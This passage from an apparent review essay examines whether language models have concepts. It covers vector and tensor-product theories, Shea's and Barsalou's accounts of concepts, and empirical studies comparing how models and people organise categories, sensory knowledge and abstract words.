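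The strong form of the hypothesis is that models represent every feature in this way. That is almost certainly false for language models, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This is compatible with the broader view that concepts are vectors, since Shepard's colours also form a circle. The weak form is only that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features. They propose testing one feature at a time, for a particular model, layer and dataset.

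Adding vectors also loses word order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so their sums are identical. A model that stored sentences as sums would lose the information about who was chasing whom. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that combining CAUSE with the things it relates "could be as simple as adding the vectors together", but a plain sum would not distinguish lightning that causes a fire from a fire that causes lightning.

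One fix is to use separate vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. But then a model would need a vector for every combination of word and position, and it couldn't apply what it learned about cats that chase to cats that are chased.

### Binding by multiplication

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a better solution, the tensor product, which binds each word to its role by multiplying their vectors. Suppose that cats are (1, 0) and dogs are (0, 1), and that the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out "chase", which is the same in both sentences, the word vectors in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (1, 1). Adding the role vectors doesn't distinguish the sentences either, because both totals become (2, 2).

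The tensor product of a word and a role is a table containing every number in the word's vector multiplied by every number in the role's vector. Each row belongs to a number from the word and each column to a number from the role. Adding the two tables for "cats chase dogs" gives

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats}\,\otimes\,\text{subject}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs}\,\otimes\,\text{object}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

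and for "dogs chase cats"

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs}\,\otimes\,\text{subject}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats}\,\otimes\,\text{object}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different representations. To find out who is doing the chasing, multiply each matrix by the subject vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \text{cats} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \text{dogs}$$

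Multiplying the matrix by the object vector recovers the other animal. The same vector for cats goes into both sentences, and any word can fill any role, so a system that can represent one sentence has what it needs to represent the other. Being able to recover the vectors also partly answers the objection by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues that the original elements lose their identity in a tensor product. No entry in the matrix stands for cats alone, but one multiplication recovers the vector for cats intact.

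The tensor product can also explain why analogies work by addition. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that when two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one representation from the other cancels everything else. "Cats chase mice" minus "dogs chase mice" leaves (cats − dogs) ⊗ subject. "Cats like milk" minus "dogs like milk" leaves the same difference, so adding it turns the dog sentence into the cat sentence in both cases.

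A drawback is the table's size. If the vectors for words and roles each have 1,000 numbers, the table has a million. Related schemes, known as vector symbolic architectures, keep the vectors short by multiplying them entry by entry. In an example from Piantadosi and colleagues, multiplying the vector for Virginia by the vector for George Washington stores the fact that Washington was born there, and dividing the result by the Washington vector gives back Virginia. One vector can store several such facts, but each answer then contains some noise. Whether trained language models do anything similar is an empirical question.

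### Does the view explain too much?

The claim that concepts are vectors predicts very little on its own, because vectors can encode concepts whether people reason by rules or by resemblance. Piantadosi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question what evidence could distinguish vector models from their rivals. Symbols have the same problem, since a computer that manipulates symbols can simulate any neural network. Neither format predicts much until someone specifies how it encodes a particular concept and what operations the system can perform. The tensor product proposal specifies both. It predicts, for example, that replacing cats ⊗ subject with foxes ⊗ subject in a hidden state will change the model's answer about who is chasing but not its answer about who is being chased.

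Another weakness is that the successes come from different kinds of vector. Vectors learned from text capture similarity, while vector symbolic architectures often use random vectors, in which cats are no closer to dogs than to Tuesday. Piantadosi and colleagues say that combining the two still needs work. The tensor product makes this easier, because it can recover words exactly as long as the role vectors are independent of one another. The vector for dogs could be (0.8, 0.6), much closer to the one for cats, and multiplying by the subject vector would still return the right animal.

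### Can a role be a meaning?

Fodor and Lepore (1991), in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, argue that meanings combine in a way that inferential roles do not. Someone might believe that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, that ten of the cows are brown, and that nine of those ten are the only dangerous cows or brown things. This person would think that about 1 percent of cows and 1 percent of brown things are dangerous, but that 90 percent of brown cows are. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the role of BROWN COW, but it doesn't come from the roles of BROWN and COW. Yet the meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of its parts, because otherwise people could not understand new phrases.

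If every inference involving a word helps fix its meaning, two people who disagree about anything seem to mean different things by all their words. One could count only inferences that hold by meaning alone, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal", but this requires a principled line between what a word means and what people believe about the thing. Fodor and Lepore point out that almost nobody in the debate thinks there is such a line.

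Vectors help with the second problem, because two people's vectors for DOG can have similar but not identical positions, so sameness of meaning becomes a matter of degree. They help less with the problem of brown cows. A thinker could build a vector for BROWN COW out of its parts and store the belief about danger separately. But this brings back the distinction between a concept and a conception, which role theorists struggle to draw.

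Others object that relations among representations don't connect them to the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) recall an older thought experiment in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each unknown word leads only to more unknown words. A language model seems to be in the same position with vectors, "trapped in a carousel of numbers". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish relational grounding, which links representations to one another, from referential grounding, which links them to things, and hold that only referential grounding solves the problem. But they think some language models achieve it, because training gives the models' internal states the causal history it requires. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, replies that the problem remains unsolved.

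Piantadosi and Hill's reply about water is weaker than it looks, because people who knew no chemistry could still point to water and drink it, so they could hardly have lacked reference. The fractions also show that relations can allow more than one interpretation. But relations and reference may not be entirely separate. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that when people refer to things, they leave traces in the relations between words, which training can turn into stable relations between numbers. Anyone who defines a concept as a representation that refers to something will want to know how those numbers refer, whether through the history of the text or through the senses.

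### Are the vectors just symbols?

A system that binds words to roles and recovers them on demand looks a lot like the symbol system Fodor and Pylyshyn described. They would say it merely implements a language of thought, a position McCoy and colleagues call implementationalism. At the other extreme, eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. McCoy and colleagues prefer a position in between, limitivism, which holds that networks come close to being symbol systems but never fully are.

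Piantadosi and colleagues would not be much troubled by the charge, since they want vectors to unify the earlier theories, including symbolic ones. This narrows the dispute over format to whether the inexactness matters. It might just be noise, or it might be useful because it lets a network learn by many small adjustments and combine strict structure with degrees of resemblance.

### Predictions for format, flexibility and data

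If concepts are vectors, the relations between a model's hidden states should match the relations between people's concepts, even if no single number in a hidden state means anything. A step that turns one singular noun into its plural should work for other nouns, although context may shift some concepts more than others. If the model only approximates symbols, it should also confuse similar things more often than dissimilar ones, which exact symbols would give no reason to expect. For example, it might confuse who chased whom more often in a sentence about two dogs of similar breeds than in one about a dog and a postman.

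On flexibility, the view predicts that what a model learns about dogs in one task will be available in other tasks that use the same vector. Performance should decline gradually as tasks become less like familiar ones, whereas exact symbols should work equally well in any combination. But even well-organised vectors do not guarantee success with new cases. McCoy and colleagues point out that if "queen" had been missing from word2vec's training text, the program would have had no sensible vector for it, however well "king", "man" and "woman" were arranged, because training organised only the words it covered.

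On this view, the first concepts should take much more data to learn than later ones. A concept's position depends on its relations to many others, so building the space could take a great deal of experience, and Piantadosi and colleagues concede that current networks use extremely large amounts of data. Once the space is built, one sentence might be enough to add a concept. Someone who reads that a quoll is a spotted, cat-sized marsupial that hunts at night can place QUOLL among concepts they already have. The symbolic view also allows for slow learning at first and fast learning later, but the two views differ on how people should generalize from a few examples. If learners find a rule, as the symbolic view holds, they should apply it with equal confidence to everything that satisfies it, but if they find a region of a space, they should become less confident as new cases get further from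 the examples.

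## The view that concepts link words to perception and memory

Someone who has only read a description of a quoll can picture one crossing the garden at night and worry about the hens. Picturing it draws on vision, while the worry comes from what the person knows and feels about foxes. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) bases a theory of concepts on this ability to use different parts of the mind in a single thought. Shea agrees with the language of thought hypothesis that thoughts have recombinable parts, but adds that each part must give access to much else in the mind.

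### A label that plugs in at both ends

Shea describes a concept as a temporary label in working memory, where people hold a few things in mind while they think. The label combines freely with other labels, as the generality constraint requires, and gives the thinker access to whatever they have stored about the thing, including facts, images, movements and feelings. Shea calls concepts "plug-and-play" devices because they connect to the systems that handle this information and let the thinker use them to simulate a situation that isn't there.

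In *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on the book, Fisher gives the example of lavender. A person who knows that lavender is a purple plant can infer that some plants are purple without imagining anything. To decide whether to plant lavender by the front door, the same person might picture it there, imagine hearing the bees hum on the way out each morning, and recall that it grows well in south-facing places. The imagined scene can lead to a decision without first being turned into a list of premises.

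People can also learn things from a simulation that they could not have worked out by reasoning. In one experiment that Shea describes, people had to say how far different glasses of water could tip before the water spilled. Those who reasoned about it usually got it wrong, but those who imagined tipping the glass got it right. Many six-year-olds say that a grain of rice weighs nothing. They change their minds if they see a grain topple a tiny card see-saw, and just as often if an experimenter only asks them what would happen. The children can then store the conclusion as an ordinary belief and reason with it.

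Brain damage can separately affect stored information and the ability to use it. People with semantic dementia lose the information, so they may be unable to name a cup or show what it is for. People with semantic aphasia still have much of the information but struggle to control how they use it. They do better on simple tasks and with hints, and are prone to slips between associated things such as squirrels and nuts. This broadly supports the distinction between a concept and a conception.

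Shea's account is vague about what ties a label to its information. In a review of Shea's book, also titled *Concepts at the Interface*, Machery (2026) points out that thinking about cats can call up poems as well as images of cats. Shea needs a reason to exclude the poems, because if they count as part of what CAT labels, almost anything could. Anyone looking for such labels in a language model would likewise have to say which information the label for cats should give access to.

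### Fisher's argument that language models lack concepts

Fisher argues from this account that language models do not have concepts, at least for now. A concept must combine with other concepts and also connect to systems that store experience and knowledge. Language models have no sensorimotor apparatus, so they can't see, smell or pick lavender, or simulate doing so. They also seem to have no long-term memory in which to store knowledge about lavender. When ChatGPT lists the pros and cons of planting it by the door, it produces a probable series of tokens that happens to express facts, rather than recalling those facts. Fisher leaves open whether models can reason abstractly.

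The premise about the senses is true of models that handle only text, but many current models also accept images, and some accept sound. Models that accept images turn pieces of a picture into vectors and process these with the vectors for words, so a photograph of lavender and the word "lavender" can produce related hidden states. Such a model can't smell or pick the plant. But a person born without a sense of smell can have the concept LAVENDER, so a thinker does not need all of these systems to have the concept, and Fisher does not say how many are enough.

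A model may also accept photographs without being able to simulate a scene. On Shea's account, the label must be able to drive the visual system when there is nothing to see, and describing a photograph well is no evidence of this ability. An experimenter could test for it by asking a model, in words alone, whether a certain chair would fit into a certain car. If the model simulates the scene, its hidden states should come to resemble those that pictures of the scene produce, and editing those states should change its answer.

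Some of the systems people use for simulation, such as a cognitive map of space, are not tied to one sense. Replying to Fisher in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea says language models don't seem to have such a map either. There is some evidence that they have something similar. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes that recovered the locations of cities and other places from the hidden states of a text-only model, though this does not show that the model uses that information. Othello-GPT does use its representation of the board, even though it never saw a board. But it had no words to connect to the board, so it is at best an example of the kind of system a concept could connect to.

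The premise about memory is weaker, because a model's weights keep what it learned in pretraining, and researchers have traced particular facts to them. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the vectors for the subject's name so the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring a state in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the answer back. They also edited the weights in one such layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to differently worded prompts.

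A model that only strung together likely words, without a store of facts, should not respond to a single edit in this way. But the store is less orderly than a person's beliefs. Roi Cohen and colleagues later found that models often failed to adjust related facts after such edits. The weights also don't change during a chat, so if a user tells a model that the lavender by the door has died, the model won't retain this afterwards unless the developer has added a separate memory.

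So language models do have stored knowledge that a label can activate, and Fisher's argument has to depend on the role of the senses. The argument would be much stronger if concepts consisted of sensory experience.

### Are concepts simulations?

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou has argued since the 1990s that concepts link words to perception and memory. In *Grounded Cognition*, Barsalou (2026) explains how a concept of dogs could develop. When a child meets a dog, memory records the states of the brain's systems for perception, movement and emotion. Replaying part of that record later simulates the dog. As memories of many dogs accumulate, perhaps linked by the word "dog", the child gains a concept that can represent dogs in general. The child doesn't need a separate symbol for dogs, unconnected to the senses.

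This view avoids having to explain how symbols or vectors that relate only to one another could mean anything. It also fits many experiments in which sensory and motor processing affects how people think. But these effects would also occur if a concept merely triggered simulations, as Shea believes. Only studies of people who lack the relevant experience or ability could distinguish the two accounts.

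One such group is patients with brain damage that affects movement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some have lost motor abilities, and the brain activity that normally accompanies a concept such as HAMMER, but can still name a picture of a hammer and say what hammers are for. If HAMMER were a simulation of hammering, they should have lost the concept too. A defender could reply that they still have visual memories of hammers. Damage to the motor cortex also does impair how people process action words. These cases are therefore evidence against the claim that motor simulation is necessary for HAMMER, but not against every form of the theory.

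Colour is a harder case for Barsalou because people perceive it only by sight, so someone born blind has no experience of red to replay. Yet *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts, and responded to them, much as sighted people do. These people presumably learned about colour largely from what others said.

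Barsalou gives language an important role in concepts, and could say that blind people acquire the concept RED through language. But if they can, a language model's lack of sight doesn't by itself show that it lacks the concept. The comparison has limits, since a blind person has other senses and has handled many of the things that sighted people call red, while a text-only model has to learn about everything through language.

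### How well models know what people sense

Xu and colleagues measured how far text can make up for missing senses. They used two sets of people's ratings of English words. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete or easy to imagine they were. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions and compared their ratings with people's for about 4,400 words.

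The models agreed well with people on most of the seven general qualities, less well on the senses, and least on movement. Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between pairs of people. They found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on any of the seven general qualities. The same was true of four of the six senses but only two of the five body parts. The other three models met this standard on two to four of the general qualities and on none of the senses or body parts.

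Xu and colleagues also compared how the words relate to one another. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people's ratings across all the senses should put pasta closer to noodles than to roses. The two OpenAI models' correlation with people was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general qualities, and about 0.2 lower for movement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The two Google models did worse on both the senses and movement, by more than 0.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in text, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

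GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether the images had helped. They first measured how strongly each of the 18 dimensions correlates with vision in people's ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most correlated with vision, which included touch. The strength of a dimension's correlation with vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

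The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is suggestive, but the models differ in many ways besides GPT-4's training on images, and OpenAI has not published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may account for some of the apparent benefit of training on images.

The ratings also do not measure whether the models can simulate sensory experience, which the theory requires. When asked how much they experienced things by smell or touch, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" do. A model can report that people experience lavender mainly by smell and sight without being able to simulate either. The study shows which facts about human experience are hard to learn from text, though most of the models it tested date from 2023.

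### Newer models and abstract words

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words. Abstract concepts have long been a problem for theories that build concepts from experience, because nobody can see or touch something like justice. But people asked what comes to mind for "art" may think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers repeated two experiments of this kind with the models. In the larger one, each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, and another model sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, feelings and other inner states, social properties, and verbal associations.

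The models gave far more verbal associations and far fewer feelings than people did. They also gave each kind of property to different words than people did. Across the 293 nouns, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. GPT-5.4's correlation with people was 0.30, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

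Part of the gap in this experiment could come from language, since the people were German speakers and the models worked in English. But the second experiment used different words and categories, and the best correlation there was also low, at 0.37 compared with 0.92 between people. The sorting did not cause the gap, because the results hardly changed when two of the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand.

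The models did much better when the question named the kind of experience. Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's agreement with people was 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between people, and larger models did better. On the 93 words in both tasks, models reached 78 percent of the human level when rating but only 32 percent when listing properties. So the models have much of the information but don't produce it as people do when asked to list properties.

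Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two small models from Google's Gemma 3 family using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For most dimensions, the strength of the best-matching feature correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. For some, it followed people's ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did. Turning up a feature made the smaller model list more properties of the matching kind. Some features also responded to unrelated words, and the researchers call this part of the work exploratory.

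The contrast between rating and listing is the important result for Shea's account, in which a concept is supposed to bring up the right information when a situation calls for it. These models often need a question that specifies which information to use. But a model trained as a helpful assistant may treat a request to list properties as a request for something like a dictionary entry. Models that had only been pretrained were moderately closer to people, which suggests that later training causes some of the difference. The result shows that the models' conceptions of JUSTICE and ART differ from people's in which information comes up first, not that the models lack the concepts.

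### What people do with words

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) argue that a word's meaning is a pointer to part of a person's conceptual knowledge, and they list five things that such knowledge lets people do. They thought the models of the time were fairly good at judging which words are similar but could not support the other things people do with words. The table compares their list with what current models can do.

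| Ability | Example from Lake and Murphy | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a scene, or understand a description of it | "That knife is in the wrong place" | Yes for pictures, if the model accepts them |
| Choose words to suit one's own desires, goals or plans | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter" | Only for goals that someone has given them |
| Respond properly to instructions | "Pick up the knife carefully" | Yes for text and software; physical actions need a robot |
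| Make and understand new combinations of concepts | "The apple train left the orchard" | Yes, judging by their answers |
| Change beliefs because of what someone says | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals" | Within a conversation, but usually not afterwards |

Goals are the hardest item on the list to judge. In Lake and Murphy's example, a diner who is handed the wrong knife says "I was hoping for a butter knife". The diner wanted a certain kind of knife before finding words for it. A model that books a flight for a user also chooses its words to achieve a goal, but that goal came from the user's words. This difference matters if the list is about where a speaker's goals come from, but not if it is about what a speaker can do with them.

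Models do far more on this list than they did in 2020, and most of the progress is in behaviour that Lake and Murphy thought would require a more human-like basis for word meaning. Either models have acquired something closer to that basis, or they do these things in a different way from people. For example, a model could give the same explanation of what an apple train is by combining information about apples and trains or by following the pattern of familiar phrases such as "coal train".

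### Predictions for the three tests

If Shea is right about what concepts are, a model that has them should contain temporary representations that can be recombined and that give access to a separate store of information. Replacing the hidden state for "lavender" with the one for "rosemary" should change what the model says about the plant's colour, smell and uses all at once. Researchers should be able to damage the store without affecting how the model combines concepts, and to disrupt the combining without damaging the store, as in the two groups of patients. In models that accept images, words alone should set off some of the same processing as pictures. Comparing people's and models' judgements of which objects are alike offers indirect evidence on whether people and models draw on similar information.

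The account also predicts where models will be inflexible. They should do well on questions that people have often answered in writing, and worse on those that people answer by imagining the situation, such as whether a chair will fit through a door if turned on its side. Training on images should help with how things look, but less with how they feel to lift or turn. Barsalou's theory makes the stronger prediction that a text-only model should have no real concept of anything that people know through the senses, however well it answers questions about it.

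The view suggests that people need relatively little language because they also learn from many other sources. A child who has stroked a cat already has most of the knowledge that the word "cat" will give access to. A model trained only on text has to piece this knowledge together from scattered remarks, which Xu and colleagues consider possible to some extent but very inefficient. If they are right, a model that also learns from images, sound or movement should need less text to reach the same level. Researchers have begun to test this by training models on video recorded from a child's point of view.

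## Whether models organise categories as people do

People's knowledge of animals and tools has a structure. They judge snakes to be more like lizards than hammers, and a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. If a language model has concepts like ours, its knowledge should have a similar structure. Psychologists infer the structure of people's knowledge from their answers to simple questions. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and also measure distances between its internal vectors.

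### Four tasks for people and models

| Task | What people do | How researchers adapt it to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Feature listing | List what is true of a thing, such as "has claws". Raters then check every feature against every thing. | Ask the model for features, then ask a yes-or-no question about every combination. |
| Triplets | Pick the odd one out of three things, or say which of two is more like a third. | Ask the same question in words, or find which two of the three vectors are closest. |
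| Similarity ratings | Rate how alike two things are, for instance from 1 to 7. | Ask for a number, or measure the angle between two vectors. |
| Typicality ratings | Rate how good an example of its category a thing is. | Compare the thing's vector with the vector for the category's name. |

Each adaptation assumes that a particular measurement in a model corresponds to a particular human judgement. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, call this assumption a linking hypothesis and warn that the link is often loose. The typicality test, for example, assumes that the vector for the word "bird" lies at the centre of the category of birds. Models also split some words into pieces, so a word may not have a single vector. When a model and people disagree, the linking hypothesis may be wrong.

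Triplets have the advantage that nobody has to use a numerical scale, and the third item provides a context. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, because both are food, but not if it is wine. The paper introduced a way to turn such choices into vectors. Each object i gets a list of numbers x_i, none of them negative, and the probability that people pair i with j and leave out k is

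$$P(i, j \mid i, j, k) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

The dot product x_i · x_j is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. With only two dimensions, food and drink, tomato might be (1, 0), milk (1, 1), wine (1, 2) and table (0, 0). For tomato, milk and table, the dot product is 1 for tomato and milk and 0 for the other pairs, so table is the odd one out with probability e/(e + 2), or 58 percent. If wine replaces table, the dot product for milk and wine is 3 and the other two are 1, so tomato is the odd one out with probability 79 percent.

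A computer adjusts the numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers to zero. Each object ends up with a few dimensions that matter, and researchers can often tell what a dimension is about from the objects that score highest on it.

The other tasks also produce a map of the objects. Researchers can compare two maps by rotating, stretching and shifting one to fit the other as closely as possible, then calculating how much of the variation in one map is explained by the other.

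### Do a model's answers agree across tasks?

If people have one body of knowledge about lizards, different tasks should produce much the same map. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. The features came from an earlier study of Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, the triplets from 18 Americans in 2022, and the similarity ratings from 10 Americans in 2023. Despite the differences in language and task, the feature map accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the triplet map and 84 percent in the rating map. Between the triplet and rating maps, the figure was 72 percent.

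They then gave all three tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3. It listed 580 different features for the 30 things. When they asked whether each thing had each feature, it answered yes for 45 percent of the combinations, ten times as many as it had listed unprompted. The map based on these answers accounted for 78 to 89 percent of the variation in the three human maps, and the map based on GPT-3's triplet choices for 69 to 82 percent. But the map based on its similarity ratings accounted for only 14 to 51 percent, and for less than half of the variation in GPT-3's other two maps.

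Suresh and colleagues suggest that people's answers come from a common core of knowledge that the task hardly affects. A language model computes a word's vector from the surrounding text, so it may have no such core.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. GPT-3's feature and triplet maps agreed at 72 percent, matching the lowest figure for people, so most of the incoherence came from the ratings. A model that was just bad at using a seven-point scale could produce the same result. The human maps also separated living from non-living things much more clearly than they separated snakes from lizards, for example, so the division between living and non-living things may account for much of the agreement. Asking models to reason step by step brought some of them closer to people, but made only some of them more consistent across tasks.

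Another 2023 paper, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*, reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared models with Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and reported that the two organise concepts in strikingly similar ways. But Wikidata is the combined work of many contributors, so its organisation may differ from that of any one person's knowledge.

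### Categories, typicality and compression

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined models' vectors instead of their answers. They digitised people's ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic 1970s studies, two of them by Rosch. They then took the vectors for these items from more than 40 models and grouped the vectors by k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is near the centre of its cluster.

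The clusters resembled people's categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the network and about 0.55 at their best layer. Model size mattered surprisingly little. A version of BERT with 340 million weights scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger, and word2vec and GloVe were also competitive. Apparently, even a fairly simple system can learn from text to group chairs with tables and robins with sparrows.

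The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues compared how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name with people's ratings of how typical the item was. For the vectors that enter the network, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that best separated categories matched people's ratings even less well.

Their main question was how people and models trade compression against meaning. The category BIRD saves effort because a thinker can treat thousands of species alike, but it loses what distinguishes a robin from a penguin. The score they used adds these two costs:

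$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}} + \beta \cdot \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

Here N is the number of items, n_c is the number in category c, e_i is an item's vector and ē_c is the centre of its category. Complexity is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category. The weight β was 1 in the comparison. A lower score is better.

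Four items on a line illustrate how the score works, with robin at 1, sparrow at 2, chair at 7 and table at 8.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 9.25 | 9.25 |
| Robin and sparrow; chair and table | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and chair; sparrow and table | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Each item alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The natural grouping is best because it keeps similar things together and needs one bit of information. Knowing that something is a bird narrows four possibilities to two.

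The k-means clusters scored better than people's categories at every number of clusters the researchers tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories because these preserve distinctions useful for flexible reasoning.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. K-means picks clusters in the model's own space to minimise the distances that the score counts as distortion. People's categories come from elsewhere, so they would almost certainly score worse whatever the model was like, and probably even if the space were built from people's own similarity judgements. There is also no evidence that the models use these clusters, which the researchers made from the vectors. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between the score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their typicality result is better evidence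 of a difference, though it depends on the assumption about category names.

### Concepts derived from descriptions

A single word can be ambiguous, as "bat" is between an animal and a piece of sports equipment. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied sensory ratings) therefore gave models descriptions instead of single words. The prompt contained some descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers treated the hidden state from which the model predicted "moon" as its representation of MOON.

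Xu and colleagues mostly used LLaMA3-70B, an open model that had only been pretrained. Given a description, it produced exactly the right word 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24. To check whether it was merely looking up the description in the prompt, they included an example with the same description as the question but a wrong answer, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead, which suggests it wasn't just looking up the description.

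The hidden states matched people's judgements well on several tests:

- In a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the correlation with people was 0.78. It was 0.46 for FastText, which stores one fixed vector per word.
- When the researchers assigned each object to the category with the nearest prototype, they matched people's categories 91 percent of the time, against 78 percent for FastText. Comparing objects with remembered exemplars worked about as well.
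- The hidden states also predicted how people rate members of a category on a particular feature, such as how fast different animals are. The median correlation over 52 combinations of category and feature was 0.82. The weakest was for the age of clothing.

The model's hidden states did less well on triplets, where they predicted which item people chose as the odd one out 52 percent of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and disagreement between people limits any prediction to about 68 percent, so the model got a little over half of the way from chance to that limit. People had made these choices from pictures, and the model's errors were most common where people relied on colour or texture.

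Xu and colleagues also used the hidden states to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions were most accurate in the parts of the visual system that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. In the areas that process simpler visual information, vectors based on people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity than the hidden states did.

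Text prediction can evidently produce hidden states that are organised much like people's knowledge. But Xu and colleagues designed their prompts to make the model work out a concept, and they caution that models may not use these representations when writing ordinary text.

### Millions of triplets and newer models

Earlier research proposed that people organise objects by properties such as size, ease of handling and whether the object is alive. According to *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), these properties describe only a small part of how people represent objects. Researchers can look for the rest by fitting vectors to triplet choices, which doesn't require them to choose the properties in advance.

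In 2025 Du and colleagues compared how objects are organised by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects and obtained 66 dimensions for each group. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, with some about categories, such as "animal-related", and others about appearance, such as "fine-grained pattern". The models' dimensions resembled the human ones and also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that models that accept images matched people's choices better than those that handle only text.

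A match like this is harder to dismiss than a high test score, because nobody told the models which dimensions to use. But the method is designed to find a small number of dimensions that people can interpret, so it is less surprising that people can interpret them. The dimensions also summarise only a model's answers. Showing that the model itself uses an "animal-related" dimension would require finding that dimension in the hidden states and testing how changing it affects the answers.

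In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open models 35,000 triplets each, drawn from 128 everyday objects, and compared the resulting maps with a human one. Three of the researchers had also worked on the much smaller 2023 study of tools and reptiles. Training a model to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. Larger models also tended to have more human-like maps, but size was not an independent predictor once the researchers accounted for other differences. The main results were similar for 213 emotion words.

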